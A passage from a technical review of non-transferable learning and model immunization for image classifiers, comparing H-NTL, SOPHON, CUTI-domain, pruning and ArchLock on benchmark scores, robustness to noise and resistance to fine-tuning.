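Hong, Xiang and Liu conclude that existing methods can't balance the two aims on complex data, but they don't explain why. One likely reason is that the network already performs poorly on the source domain. With 65 or 345 classes, many wrong answers are nearly as plausible as the right one, and a small change to weights that serve both domains can change the prediction. Office-Home also has few pictures per class. Hong and colleagues' 2024 experiments used 3,000 training pictures for its 65 classes, or about 46 each.

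Small pictures make this harder. The same experiments tested one Office-Home pair, from product photographs to clip art, at three sizes. An ordinary model's source accuracy was 65.6% at 32 pixels, 75.6% at 64 and 86.0% at the original 224. At 224 pixels, H-NTL scored 84.9% on the source and reduced target accuracy from 35.5% to 3.6%. Shrinking the pictures to 64 pixels may partly explain the failure on Office-Home in NTLBench. One pair of domains isn't enough to confirm this, and there is no similar test for DomainNet.

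### A score that can favour useless models

Hong, Xiang and Liu combine the two accuracies in an overall score, the mean of source accuracy and target error:

$$\text{overall score}=\frac{\text{source accuracy}+(100-\text{target accuracy})}{2}$$

With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every picture the same answer is right 10% of the time in both domains, so it scores (10 + 90)/2 = 50. An unrestricted model that is right every time in both domains also scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50. The ordinary model for CIFAR10 and STL10 scores 61.3, only about eleven points more than the model that ignores its input.

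The score also weights a point of source accuracy and a point of target error equally, which gives ordinary training the best score on DomainNet. The last two columns of the table below show how much source accuracy each method kept and how much target accuracy it removed, both relative to ordinary training and counting only accuracy above the chance level of 0.3%.

| Training on DomainNet | Source / target | Overall score | Source accuracy kept | Target accuracy removed |
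|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6 / 9.9 | 67.9 | 100% | 0% |
| H-NTL | 33.3 / 2.1 | 65.6 | 73% | 81% |
| SOPHON | 30.1 / 2.5 | 63.8 | 66% | 77% |
| CUTI-domain | 14.0 / 2.0 | 56.0 | 30% | 82% |
| Original method | 7.6 / 1.4 | 53.1 | 16% | 88% |
| CUPI-domain | 0.8 / 0.3 | 50.3 | 1% | 100% |

A method that kept all 45.6 points on the source and pushed the target down to chance would score 72.7. That is less than five points above leaving the model unrestricted, and losing ten points of source accuracy would erase the gain. Whether removing 81% of the transfer justifies keeping only 73% of the source accuracy depends on the owner, and a single score doesn't show that tradeoff.

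Hong, Xiang and Liu used the score to choose each method's settings, so it also influenced the accuracies. CUPI-domain's result on DomainNet is therefore the best of five settings by that score. A nearly unrestricted model would have scored in the high sixties, so the other four settings probably failed too.

Another problem is that the score rewards target accuracies below chance. CUTI-domain's target accuracy on TerraInc is 0.8%, which is below chance because TerraInc has far fewer than a hundred classes. Perhaps the model labels nearly every target picture as a rare animal. That protects the model no better than random guessing does, but the TerraInc result decides the ranking. Hong, Xiang and Liu name CUTI-domain as the best method overall, and it leads H-NTL by 82.4 to 81.9 on average. Without TerraInc, H-NTL leads by 81.3 to 80.9. With all nine collections included, H-NTL also leads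 if source accuracy counts twice as much as target error.

### The 2024 comparison with the original method

A year earlier, Hong and colleagues made a narrower comparison between H-NTL, which they invented, and the original method. They used three randomly chosen pairs of digit datasets and three pairs of harder datasets, and repeated the harder ones at two image sizes. They ran each experiment three times and reported the averages. The table gives source and target accuracy in per cent for both settings.

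| Source to target | Pixels | Ordinary | Original, target-specified | H-NTL, target-specified | Original, source-only | H-NTL, source-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M to MNIST | 32 | 94.3 / 97.5 | 88.3 / 8.5 | 93.1 / 9.9 | 89.7 / 22.9 | 92.1 / 13.4 |
| SVHN to SYN-D | 32 | 87.5 / 50.3 | 81.3 / 10.3 | 88.1 / 9.2 | 86.2 / 18.6 | 86.7 / 10.7 |
| SYN-D to MNIST | 32 | 98.2 / 55.3 | 89.5 / 9.2 | 97.1 / 11.0 | 96.3 / 14.4 | 95.2 / 10.5 |
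| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 32 | 81.1 / 61.6 | 79.8 / 49.6 | 80.6 / 28.1 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 76.3 / 52.7 |
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 64 | 86.6 / 67.6 | 86.5 / 9.9 | 87.6 / 9.6 | 84.7 / 47.2 | 86.6 / 9.8 |
| VisDA | 32 | 89.7 / 22.4 | 88.5 / 8.3 | 91.7 / 8.1 | 91.7 / 17.5 | 91.6 / 9.3 |
| VisDA | 64 | 93.4 / 35.6 | 93.3 / 8.5 | 94.6 / 8.2 | 91.9 / 18.4 | 94.9 / 7.8 |
| Office-Home | 32 | 65.6 / 23.6 | 62.8 / 15.9 | 65.6 / 5.5 | 60.7 / 19.1 | 63.7 / 14.4 |
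| Office-Home | 64 | 75.6 / 31.6 | 74.1 / 22.3 | 76.4 / 6.7 | 71.2 / 27.0 | 71.6 / 16.0 |

H-NTL has the larger gap between source and target accuracy in every row and both settings. When the target was known, the original method lost 3.1 points of source accuracy on average, while H-NTL gained 0.3. Without target data, the original method lost 1.8 points and H-NTL lost 1.5, so H-NTL's larger gap there comes mostly from lower target accuracy.

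The measured loss of accuracy on digits varies with who runs the test. The original method lost between 6.0 and 8.7 points of source accuracy here and 2.1 points in NTLBench, while Wang and colleagues reported relative losses of 1% to 2.3% when they introduced it.

Office-Home shows this even more clearly. At 64 pixels, H-NTL scored 76.4% and 6.7% in 2024 but 51.1% and 17.0% in NTLBench. The 2024 experiments used a deeper network, VGG-19 rather than VGG-13, and their source images were product photographs, which have no backgrounds and may be unusually easy. An owner with messier pictures probably won't match the 2024 result.

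Higher resolution helps H-NTL on natural pictures in both the target-specified and source-only settings. At VisDA's original width of 112 pixels, an ordinary model scored 97.5% on the source and 42.6% on the target, target-specified H-NTL scored 97.8% and 8.3%, and source-only H-NTL scored 96.7% and 8.2%. On Office-Home at 224 pixels, the source-only version scored 83.3% on the source and 10.1% on the target, compared with 3.6% on the target for the target-specified version. Larger pictures therefore reduce the disadvantage of training without target data but don't eliminate it.

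H-NTL's main setting is λ_t, the weight on the target half of the student's loss. Hong and colleagues varied it from 0.0001 to 10 on CIFAR10 and VisDA. When the weight was too small, the student didn't learn the style scores and kept its target accuracy, and when it was too large, the student failed to learn the source. The source-only version was more sensitive to the weight because its substitute target pictures only approximate the real target. A value of 1 worked for every pair in the table, so an owner may not need to tune it. The number of restyling operations matters less for source accuracy, since it mostly affects the target.

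### Why some restricted models beat ordinary training

H-NTL has higher source accuracy than ordinary training in six of the nine target-specified rows, although the gain on Office-Home at 32 pixels is only a rounding difference. A restriction shouldn't improve a model, so the gains must come from something else in the training.

One possible explanation is that H-NTL uses more data. Its autoencoder also learns from labelled target pictures, which doubles the number of examples that contribute to the student's content scores. In the source-only setting, the extra examples are altered copies of source pictures, and training on such copies is a standard way to improve ordinary classifiers too.

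The training settings also differed. The ordinary models used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32 images, while H-NTL used a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128. The results don't show how an ordinary model would have performed with H-NTL's settings.

Part of H-NTL's gain may reflect a weak baseline, and the same may be true of the original method. The source-only version of that method scored 83.1% on CIFAR10 at 32 pixels, two points above the official baseline of ordinary training. Its accuracy on STL10 rose as well, so the restriction had evidently failed and the model was close to an ordinary one trained in another way. In NTLBench, where Hong, Xiang and Liu gave all methods the same network and data split, no restricted model beat ordinary training on the source of any collection.

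### Noisy pictures and third-party domains

Source accuracy measures how well a model does on new images from the same collection as its training images, so it doesn't capture any loss of accuracy that appears when the images change slightly. In *Your Transferability Barrier Is Fragile*, Hong, Shen and Liu trained models to work on MNIST and fail on MNIST-M, then tested them on domains not used in training.

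The first tests used other digit sets. An ordinary MNIST model scored 37.9% on SVHN and 35.3% on SYN-D. The original method scored 12.3% and 13.5%, and CUTI-domain scored 10.0% and 10.3%. Training against MNIST-M had removed nearly all the transfer to these two domains, which the training had not targeted.

They also added random noise to source pictures, which let them control how far the pictures moved from the source. The table gives accuracy by the standard deviation of the noise. The CIFAR10 models had STL10 as their target.

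| Source pictures | Noise | Ordinary | Original method | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 9.1% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 72.1% | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 33.4% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.05 | 100.0% | 56.0% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.1 | 97.4% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.2 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.3 | 56.6% | 9.6% | 9.8% |

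The noisy pictures seem to be training pictures, because the ordinary CIFAR10 model got 100% of them right at the lowest noise level but only 86.6% of clean pictures it had not seen. The columns can therefore be compared with one another but not with test accuracies elsewhere, and all the models would probably do worse on new noisy pictures.

The columns still differ greatly. On CIFAR10, noise of 0.1 lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by less than three points but reduced both restricted models to chance. Noise did less harm on MNIST, perhaps because plain digits are easy to recognise through it. Gentler changes can also lower a restricted model's accuracy. On randomly cropped MNIST pictures, the original method scored 88.6%, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary model, though CUTI-domain was unaffected at 99.5%.

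Hong, Shen and Liu found that both restricted models put all target pictures into a single class and tend to put slightly noisy source pictures into the same one. This explains why CUTI-domain's score stays at exactly 9.1% on MNIST, about the share of pictures that show any one digit. The models also become more confident as the noise grows, as measured by the highest class score before the network converts its scores to probabilities. In an ordinary model, that score falls when the pictures become unfamiliar.

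CUTI-domain showed the same patterns on ResNet, a newer type of network, though with less extreme confidence. The original method couldn't preserve source accuracy while lowering target accuracy on ResNet.

These tests didn't include H-NTL. Its student learns to copy finite scores on target pictures, so training doesn't push its confidence up without limit, as maximising an error can. It is unknown whether slight noise would also make H-NTL fail.

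### Sharp and flat losses

Hong, Shen and Liu explain the damage through the loss landscape, which shows how the loss changes when the network's weights move slightly from their trained values. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if the loss hardly changes. Earlier research had linked flat minima to better accuracy on new domains.

In their plots, restricted models are at an extremely sharp minimum for the source task and a much flatter one for failing on the target. They conclude that the failure generalises better than the correct behaviour, which holds only close to the source pictures. Nearly everywhere else, the network applies what it learned for the target.

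The plots fit this account but don't establish the cause. They describe changes to weights, while the damage comes from changes to pictures, and the link between the two is a correlation. A simpler explanation is that the network may switch from correct answers to a fixed one very close to the source, so that a little noise is enough to move a picture past the switch. Training requires correct answers only on clean source pictures, and the network can satisfy the target term by giving one fixed answer to everything else. The loss doesn't specify where between CIFAR10 and STL10 the switch should happen.

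A later result supports the idea that the boundary lies close to the source. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, studied how to copy a restricted model's knowledge without its training data. They used an adversarial attack, which searches for the small change to a picture that most alters the prediction. Predictions on source pictures changed easily, while those on target pictures were hard to change. Ordinary classifiers are also vulnerable to such attacks, but the restriction adds an asymmetry, with source pictures near a boundary and target pictures far from one.

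### When a legitimate user's pictures change

A paying customer's pictures usually change over time. The wildlife park might replace a camera, or photograph its camels at dusk, when sensors produce more noise. An ordinary model's accuracy falls gradually under such changes, whereas that of the restricted models above can drop suddenly to chance.

If half of a customer's pictures pick up noise of 0.05 on the CIFAR10 scale, the ordinary model's accuracy should stay near 86.6%, because it hardly reacts to noise at this level. The original method's model scores 84.1% on clean pictures and about 56% on noisy ones, which averages to 70%. This customer would therefore lose roughly 17 points of accuracy, compared with 2.5 points on clean pictures alone. The true loss could be larger, since the 56% probably comes from training pictures.

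High confidence makes the errors harder to catch. Many users send uncertain predictions to a person for checking, which works only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Here, the model's confidence in its wrong answers rises as the pictures get noisier. A user could instead track how often each label appears and raise an alarm when one suddenly becomes common. That would reveal a faulty camera after a few dozen pictures, but not which answers were wrong.

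Owners can also reduce the damage during training. Hong, Shen and Liu proposed an extra loss term, originally as a defence against an attack that exploits these failures. Their method alters each batch of source pictures in several ways, such as adding noise or blurring, finds the alteration that changes the predictions most, and trains the model to answer as it did on the clean pictures. Adding the term to CUTI-domain changed accuracy only slightly on CIFAR10 and STL10, from 84.3% to 83.6% on the source and from 9.9% to 10.0% on the target. On VisDA, source accuracy rose from 93.3% to 95.4% and target accuracy fell, as intended, from 10.3% to 7.0%.

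With this term, the model handled noisy source pictures much as an ordinary model would, even though the term doesn't directly flatten the loss. This suggests that much of the damage comes from where the network's boundary lies, and could be avoided even when the model is trained to fail on a known target. The source-only setting is harder to repair this way, because H-NTL's version trains the model to fail on blurred and otherwise altered source pictures.

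## Does the restriction survive further training?

Existing restrictions usually don't survive further training by someone who has the model's weights and suitable data. For NTLBench, Hong, Xiang and Liu trained models on CIFAR10 and STL10 with each of the five methods, then put every model through fifteen kinds of further training. For each method, at least one of the fifteen raised target accuracy from between 10% and 25% to above 50%. Some defences prepare a model for such training in advance. Their inventors report much better results, but these depend heavily on how the tester trains the model.

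### What the holder of a model might have

The tests assume that the holder has all the weights and can change them. They differ in the data available:

- **Source data.** A customer of the wildlife park has some labelled pictures from the park.
- **Labelled target data.** The holder has pictures from the zoo and knows which animal each one shows.
- **Unlabelled target data.** The holder has the zoo pictures without the names. Hong, Xiang and Liu consider this more realistic than having labels, and say that nobody had studied it before.

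In every case, the holder had 10% of the training set and trained for up to 50 passes over it. The tests with labelled data from either domain included four basic kinds of fine-tuning, which updated either the whole network or only its last layer. A fifth test with labelled source data used a procedure designed to undo non-transferable training. The six tests with unlabelled data used methods from domain adaptation research.

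Each cell in the table gives source accuracy, then target accuracy, in percent, after whichever test in that column raised target accuracy most. For comparison, ordinary training gave 88.2 / 65.7.

| Method | As released | Source data, plain fine-tuning | Source data, strongest test | Labelled target data | Unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 83.9 / 9.9 | 84.2 / 10.0 | 81.7 / 44.3 | 23.9 / 37.8 | 71.5 / 52.8 |
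| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 85.3 / 10.9 | 81.3 / 61.0 | 13.3 / 15.9 | 76.1 / 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 87.8 / 16.2 | 86.3 / 63.7 | 84.7 / 53.3 | 85.0 / 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 82.2 / 38.1 | 83.8 / 60.1 | 68.0 / 72.9 | 64.8 / 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 85.3 / 11.4 | 83.1 / 60.6 | 51.9 / 58.4 | 82.4 / 43.6 |

For most methods, plain fine-tuning on source data restored almost no target accuracy. This is expected because more source images barely change the weights of a model that already labels most of them correctly. The exception is SOPHON, which started with poor source accuracy and improved on both source and target data during fine-tuning.

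The strongest source-data test raised target accuracy to between 44% and 64%. H-NTL ended within two points of an ordinary model's target accuracy and lost only one point on the source. Earlier papers had reported that the original method and CUTI-domain withstood watermark-removal attempts using up to 30% of the source data, but those attempts weren't designed for this kind of restriction. None of the five methods in the table includes the loss term that Hong, Shen and Liu proposed as a defence against the strongest test.

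When models were retrained on labelled target data, source accuracy often collapsed too. The original method's model reached 37.8% on the target but fell to 23.9% on the source. This does little to protect the owner, because a thief who wants both abilities can keep an untouched copy for the source and use the retrained one for the target.

CUTI-domain's model ended near chance on both domains when the holder had labels, but reached 63.8% when the holder had none. A holder with labels can ignore them and do at least as well as one without, so the low score reflects a training run that went badly. The figures in the table are therefore only lower bounds on what a persistent holder could recover.

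Results with unlabelled data also varied widely. On the original method's model, two of the six procedures left both accuracies at about 9%, while another raised target accuracy to 52.8%.

### Low accuracy and missing information

Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-transferable Pruning* that a model can have a high loss on target pictures either because its features no longer separate the classes or because its classifier maps good features to the wrong labels. If only the classifier is at fault, the model is easy to repair, because whoever holds it still has useful features.

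The difference follows from how information passes through a network. Let h be the output of an early layer, z the final representation and ŷ the predicted label. Each is computed from the one before, so none can contain information about the true label that its predecessor lacked:

$$I(\hat y;y)\;\le\;I(z;y)\;\le\;I(h;y)\;\le\;I(x;y)$$

Measuring accuracy tests only the model's final output. The label information may have been lost only in the last layer, in which case the earlier layers are as useful as before.

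Retraining only the last layer on labelled target data tests whether the features reaching that layer still separate the target classes. In NTLBench, target accuracy after this retraining was between 9.6% and 12.1% for the four methods other than SOPHON. This might mean that the information needed to separate the classes was lost before the last layer, but not necessarily in the feature extractor. In a three-layer classifier like the one Wang and colleagues used, the first two layers could remove that information even if the feature extractor still separates the classes.

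The tests with unlabelled data give clearer evidence. The accuracy of CUTI-domain's model on target pictures rose from 10.7% to 63.8% without any target labels, so its knowledge of which pictures were dogs and which were trucks must have come from the released weights. The restriction had hidden that knowledge without removing it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites studies suggesting that many unlearning methods for language models similarly suppress access to knowledge that remains in the weights.

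Even if a representation contains no label information, the model isn't permanently useless, because the pictures still show the animals and training can rebuild the lost features from them. A better test is whether starting from the released weights saves the holder any work.

### What would a fresh model reach?

To find out whether the restriction survives further training, a tester has to compare the retrained model with a fresh model trained on the same target data. If the fresh model does as well, whoever holds the protected weights gained nothing from them. If it does worse, the protection failed at least in part, even if the protected model's accuracy on the target domain was low at release.

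NTLBench doesn't include this comparison, so its 53.3% for H-NTL and 72.9% for SOPHON are hard to judge, but other experiments allow a rough one. STL10 has 13,000 labelled pictures, so 10% of NTLBench's training set would be about 1,000 at most. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a network from random weights on no more than 5,000 STL10 pictures and reached 46.3%, while French and colleagues reached 67.8% with all 5,000. A fresh model trained on a fifth as many would probably do worse than either, which suggests that starting from the released SOPHON model gave a real advantage. The margin for H-NTL is too small to show whether it did the same, because the networks and image sizes differ between experiments.

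The source-data tests also need a comparison with a fresh model trained on 10% of the source data. That model would transfer to the target to some extent, and only target accuracy above its level can be attributed to the released weights.

Anyone can download a network trained on ImageNet, so a thief would compare the stolen model with that as a starting point, not only with random weights. Comparing a restricted model with the alternatives also helps show whether the restriction would prevent misuse. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a network trained from random weights reached 98.4% on MNIST, so restricting one model would hardly stop anybody from reading handwritten digits.

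*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) counts protection as successful only if a simple classifier is harder to train on the protected features than directly on the input. This standard is demanding because features that merely fail to help training do not meet it.

### SOPHON simulates the fine-tuning

Deng and colleagues designed SOPHON to resist an attacker who has labelled target data and trains the whole model on it. Their goal, which they call *non-fine-tunable learning*, is that fine-tuning the protected model should take at least as much effort as training from scratch. If it takes less, they count that as a partial success for the attacker.

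The objective is:

$$\min_\theta\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi,\;x\sim T}\big[L(\phi(f_\theta)(x))\big]\;+\;\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[L(f_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here φ is a fine-tuning method, φ(f_θ) is the model after that fine-tuning, and μ sets the weight on source accuracy. If φ leaves the model unchanged, this objective reduces to the basic non-transferable one.

No formula gives the result of fine-tuning, so SOPHON runs it. Each round works as follows:

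1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on target pictures for 50 steps, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size.
2. After every step, measure the copy's loss on other target pictures, and add up the 50 results.
3. Change the original model's weights so that copies fine-tuned from it would do worse.
4. Train the original model for one step on source pictures.

Computing the exact gradient for the third step would require second derivatives, because the gradient depends on how a change to the original weights affects all 50 steps that follow. SOPHON uses a first-order approximation that ignores the second derivatives and so takes less compute. The technique comes from meta-learning, where researchers use it to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly, but SOPHON uses it to find starting weights that make learning slow.

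Training lasts 800 rounds on three A100 graphics processors, each of which simulates one fine-tuning run per round. These runs total 120,000 simulated steps, 24 times as many as the 5,000 steps in the standard test of the finished model.

### Three losses that settle down

Deng and colleagues show five runs in which they tried to maximise the ordinary loss on target pictures and the loss jumped, diverged or became undefined. They replaced it with two alternatives for classifiers and report no instability in more than 200 uses.

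The first, inverse cross-entropy, is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. Its gradient with respect to that label's score is p, so it is large at p = 0.9 and almost zero at p = 0.01. The second measures how far the predicted probabilities are from equal. With C classes, its gradient with respect to each class's score is that class's predicted probability minus 1/C, which is zero when the probabilities are equal.

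The inverse cross-entropy loss needs labels and suppresses one task, such as guessing a person's race from a photograph, while other tasks on the same faces can remain possible. The equal-probabilities loss suppresses every classification of those faces and doesn't need labels.

Inverse cross-entropy can also teach a model to avoid the right answer. In some of Deng and colleagues' runs, SOPHON's accuracy on CIFAR10 was about 1%, far below the 10% expected by chance, so the predictions must still have carried information about the class.

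The third loss is for diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. They normally learn to predict the noise added to a picture. SOPHON instead trains them to predict zero noise on target pictures, so they remove nothing.

### SOPHON's results on classifiers and diffusion models

For the main classifier tests, Deng and colleagues started with CAFormer, a network with 54 million weights, trained on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. They restricted it on one dataset at a time and then fine-tuned it on that dataset for 20 passes, using different pictures for the defence and the test. The datasets included CINIC, a larger relative of CIFAR10.

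| Restricted data | Trained from scratch | Ordinary model, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL10 | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

The protected models did far worse than fresh ones, so under these conditions a holder would do better to train a new model from scratch. Source accuracy fell from 99.6% to between 96.2% and 97.8%. The 19.6% on SVHN matches the share of 1s among its test digits, so that model was probably still predicting 1 for every image after 20 passes.

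A model trained with the original method had no such resistance. When the whole network was fine-tuned on CIFAR10, it scored between 84.4% and 86.7%, about the same as an unprotected model. These scores are far above the 37.8% in NTLBench, which is further evidence that the benchmark's figures for labelled data are lower bounds.

The diffusion model learned to generate pictures from CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR10, and SOPHON restricted it on photographs of celebrities' faces. The measure is the average squared error in the predicted noise. Always predicting zero gives an error of about 1, because the noise has a variance of 1. On the faces, the protected model started at 0.990 and reached 0.705 after 20 passes of fine-tuning, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The protected model's error on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

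The protected diffusion model's error was still falling when the test ended, down from 0.750 five passes earlier. It is also unclear how well the method would work on larger systems. *Patronus* (2025) argues that such methods don't carry over easily to text-to-image models, which have more components and far more knowledge from pre-training.

### Longer training changes the result

Deng and colleagues also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. With two of five standard optimisers, accuracy on CIFAR10 stayed near 10% for 20 passes. With the other three, accuracy had begun to climb by then, so they trained for another 30 passes. Two of these three reached 75.6% and 78.8%, more than ten points above training from scratch. The third averaged 49.8% but varied greatly between repeats.

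This was partial success for the attacker by the paper's own definition, as the conference's reviewers pointed out in comments published with the paper. Deng and colleagues estimate that the attack took about ten times as many passes as training from scratch, and the result was still below the roughly 87% to 90% that an unprotected model reached with the same optimisers.

Resistance may have faded because SOPHON simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning, while the 50 passes in this test amount to 12,500 steps. SOPHON's training makes the early steps of fine-tuning unproductive but doesn't directly control what happens much later.

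### Why NTLBench's results look so different

In NTLBench, training on labelled target data raised SOPHON's target accuracy to 72.9%, the highest of any method. This is partly because the restriction had not worked in the first place. Before further training, the model already scored 24.8% on the target and only 69.5% on the source, whereas all of Deng and colleagues' protected classifiers started near 10% on the target and above 91% on the source.

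Too little training is a likely cause. Hong, Xiang and Liu note that SOPHON needs far more passes than most methods, yet they held it to the same limit of 50. They also chose settings by accuracy on release, which does not measure resistance to fine-tuning, and SOPHON uses most of its computation to build that resistance.

The task was harder too, because the model had to recognise dogs in one collection while becoming unable to learn them in the other. ImageNette's classes mostly differ from those in the restricted datasets, so the two aims conflict less. The type of network probably matters less, because a protected VGG network in Deng and colleagues' tests reached only 18.0% after 20 passes, though it too was the weakest of the five networks they tried.

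Finally, the choice of optimiser and length of training can move the result from about 10% to nearly 80% in the paper's experiments. The two studies differ in all these respects, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A fair retest would train SOPHON with its full budget on CIFAR10 and STL10, then fine-tune it until accuracy stopped rising.

### Removing weights

Ding and colleagues argue that a network restricted by training alone still has enough capacity to relearn the target domain. Their method, non-transferable pruning, deletes most of the weights and retrains the rest. Unlike MAP, which also prunes a model, non-transferable pruning was designed and tested for the case where someone who has the model fine-tunes all of its weights.

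The loss has three parts. Two are familiar, the ordinary loss on source pictures and a capped term that rewards error on the target. The third, the Fisher term, reduces the separation between target classes in the representation:

$$R=\gamma\;\frac{\sum_c\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|}{\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|}$$

The numerator measures how far each class's average vector, z̄_c, lies from the average of all the classes, z̄. The denominator measures how widely pictures spread around their own class average, and γ is a weight. Suppose each picture has a single feature. If two camel pictures have values 0.9 and 1.1 and two sheep pictures have −0.9 and −1.1, the ratio is 2/0.4 = 5. If each class instead has one picture at −1 and one at 1, both class averages are zero, so the ratio is zero and the feature no longer distinguishes camels from sheep.

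A ratio of zero can still leave the classes distinguishable. If camels are at −2 and 2 and sheep are at −1 and 1, both averages are zero, but distance from zero still identifies every animal. Ding and colleagues prove only that some network both minimises the ratio and makes two equally common classes indistinguishable, and training may find a different network.

To choose which weights to delete, the method keeps two versions of them, W and Z, and alternates between three updates:

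1. Train W on the loss, with an added penalty for differing from Z.
2. Set Z to W plus a running correction, then shrink every value towards zero by a fixed amount, so that small values become exactly zero. If the amount is 0.1, then 0.35 becomes 0.25 and 0.05 becomes 0.
3. Add the remaining difference between W and Z to the correction, which pulls them together in the next round.

The training uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, a technique for splitting a hard optimisation problem into easier ones. It stops when the loss settles or the network reaches the maximum sparsity, by default 99% of weights at zero. Sparsity has to be high to help. When Ding and colleagues simply deleted the smallest weights of an ordinary digit classifier, heavy pruning reduced transfer but light pruning sometimes increased it.

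### Scoring a model by its learning curve

Ding and colleagues' other contribution is a score with the fresh model built in. They fine-tune the protected model on target samples of different sizes, train a fresh model on the same samples, and plot both accuracies against the logarithm of the sample size n. The score is the area between the curves:

$$\text{SLC-AUC}=\int\big(A_{\text{fine-tuned}}(n)-A_{\text{fresh}}(n)\big)\;d\log n$$

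SLC-AUC stands for "area under the sample-wise learning curve". The score is positive if the released weights help on balance and negative if they hurt. If the protected model's accuracy is 0.2 lower than the fresh one's at every training-set size from 100 to 10,000 pictures, the score is −0.4 with base-10 logarithms.

A score near zero is ambiguous, because the weights could help someone who trains them further on a hundred pictures but hurt someone who uses ten thousand. The full curves are therefore more informative than the score.

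On VGG-11 networks, the average score across the twenty ordered pairs of the five digit sets is −0.40 for non-transferable pruning, 1.04 for the original method and 1.27 for CUTI-domain. Ding and colleagues report an overall average of −0.54 for their method. Sixteen of the twenty pruned models had negative scores. The clearest failures were between SVHN and SYN-D, with scores of about 0.5 in each direction, probably because both contain coloured digits that look alike. Source accuracy fell about as much as with the original method.

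One of their tests shows how much the result depends on the fine-tuning settings. They fine-tuned models from MNIST to USPS with 10% of the data, trying three learning rates and updating either the whole network or only the last layers. Across these settings, CUTI-domain's accuracy ranged from 7% to 96%, while the pruned model's stayed between 13% and 32%. Testing only the setting that gave 7% would have made CUTI-domain look more secure than the pruned model.

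The method worked less well on harder images. A model for ImageNette, restricted on a set of ten dog breeds, scored 43.7% on the breeds, compared with 64.8% for a network trained on them directly. When the datasets were swapped, the model for dog breeds scored 68.7% on ImageNette, compared with 83.3% for direct training, and its accuracy on the breeds fell by six points. For some networks trained without labels, the target classes still formed visible clusters after pruning. Ding and colleagues also warn that the method is sensitive to its settings, especially the cap on target error and the weight on the Fisher term.

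EncoderLock, from *Probe-Me-Not* (2024), has the narrower aim of protecting a feature extractor against someone who trains a new classifier on its features. On digit datasets with VGG-11, it reduced accuracy on the target domain by up to 78.7% and on the source domain by at most 3.5%.

### Searching for an architecture that transfers badly

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but usually keeps its architecture, meaning which operations it performs and how they connect. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2024), in *ArchLock*, therefore search for an architecture that works well on the source task and badly on others:

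$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;L_S(a,W_S^*)-\beta\sum_i L_{T_i}(a,W_{T_i}^*)$$

Here W* is the best set of weights for architecture a on each task, so the formula assumes that the attacker trains as well as possible. Setting β to zero gives an ordinary search for the architecture that performs best on the source task.

Because training thousands of architectures would take too long, ArchLock uses a small network to predict which of two architectures will do better on a given task. This predictor learns from seven quick measurements of untrained networks, and a majority of the measurements decides each comparison. An evolutionary search then repeatedly alters good candidates and ranks the results, giving source rank twice the weight of target rank.

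When the target task is unknown, ArchLock uses ten artificial tasks instead. It represents tasks as vectors and generates these ten at a set similarity to the source task, 0.9 by default on a scale where 1 means identical. Protection was weaker when the artificial tasks were less similar to the source.

Zhou and colleagues report reductions in transfer of up to about 30% and 50% on two public collections of architectures. These figures are based on an architecture's rank within its collection, and the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. The table compares ordinary search with ArchLock when the target is known. ImageNet-16-120 contains images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

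| Source to target | Target accuracy: ordinary / ArchLock | Better than this share of architectures: ordinary / ArchLock |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 to CIFAR-100 | 73.0% / 68.7% | 99.95% / 82.78% |
| CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-16-120 | 46.5% / 37.3% | 99.84% / 54.84% |
| ImageNet-16-120 to CIFAR10 | 91.2% / 88.7% | 99.94% / 76.59% |

An accuracy of 88.7% on CIFAR10 would hardly deter an attacker. The results also provide little evidence about stolen weights, because the accuracies come from the benchmark's records of how each architecture performs when trained on the target task. They show that some architectures learn a task less well than others. The experiment doesn't test whether weights trained on the source would still help someone with few pictures learn the target task.

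### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Several recent defences try to make fine-tuning slow. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* does so through the condition number κ, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its gentlest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a suitable step size, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times the initial squared distance. After 100 steps, that factor is 0.00003 when κ is 10 and 0.90 when κ is 1,000.

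This is only an upper bound, so a large κ allows slow learning but does not guarantee it. Nguyen and colleagues show that progress also depends on the size of the gradients. Their defence, developed mainly for language models, adds flat regions where the gradients are small.

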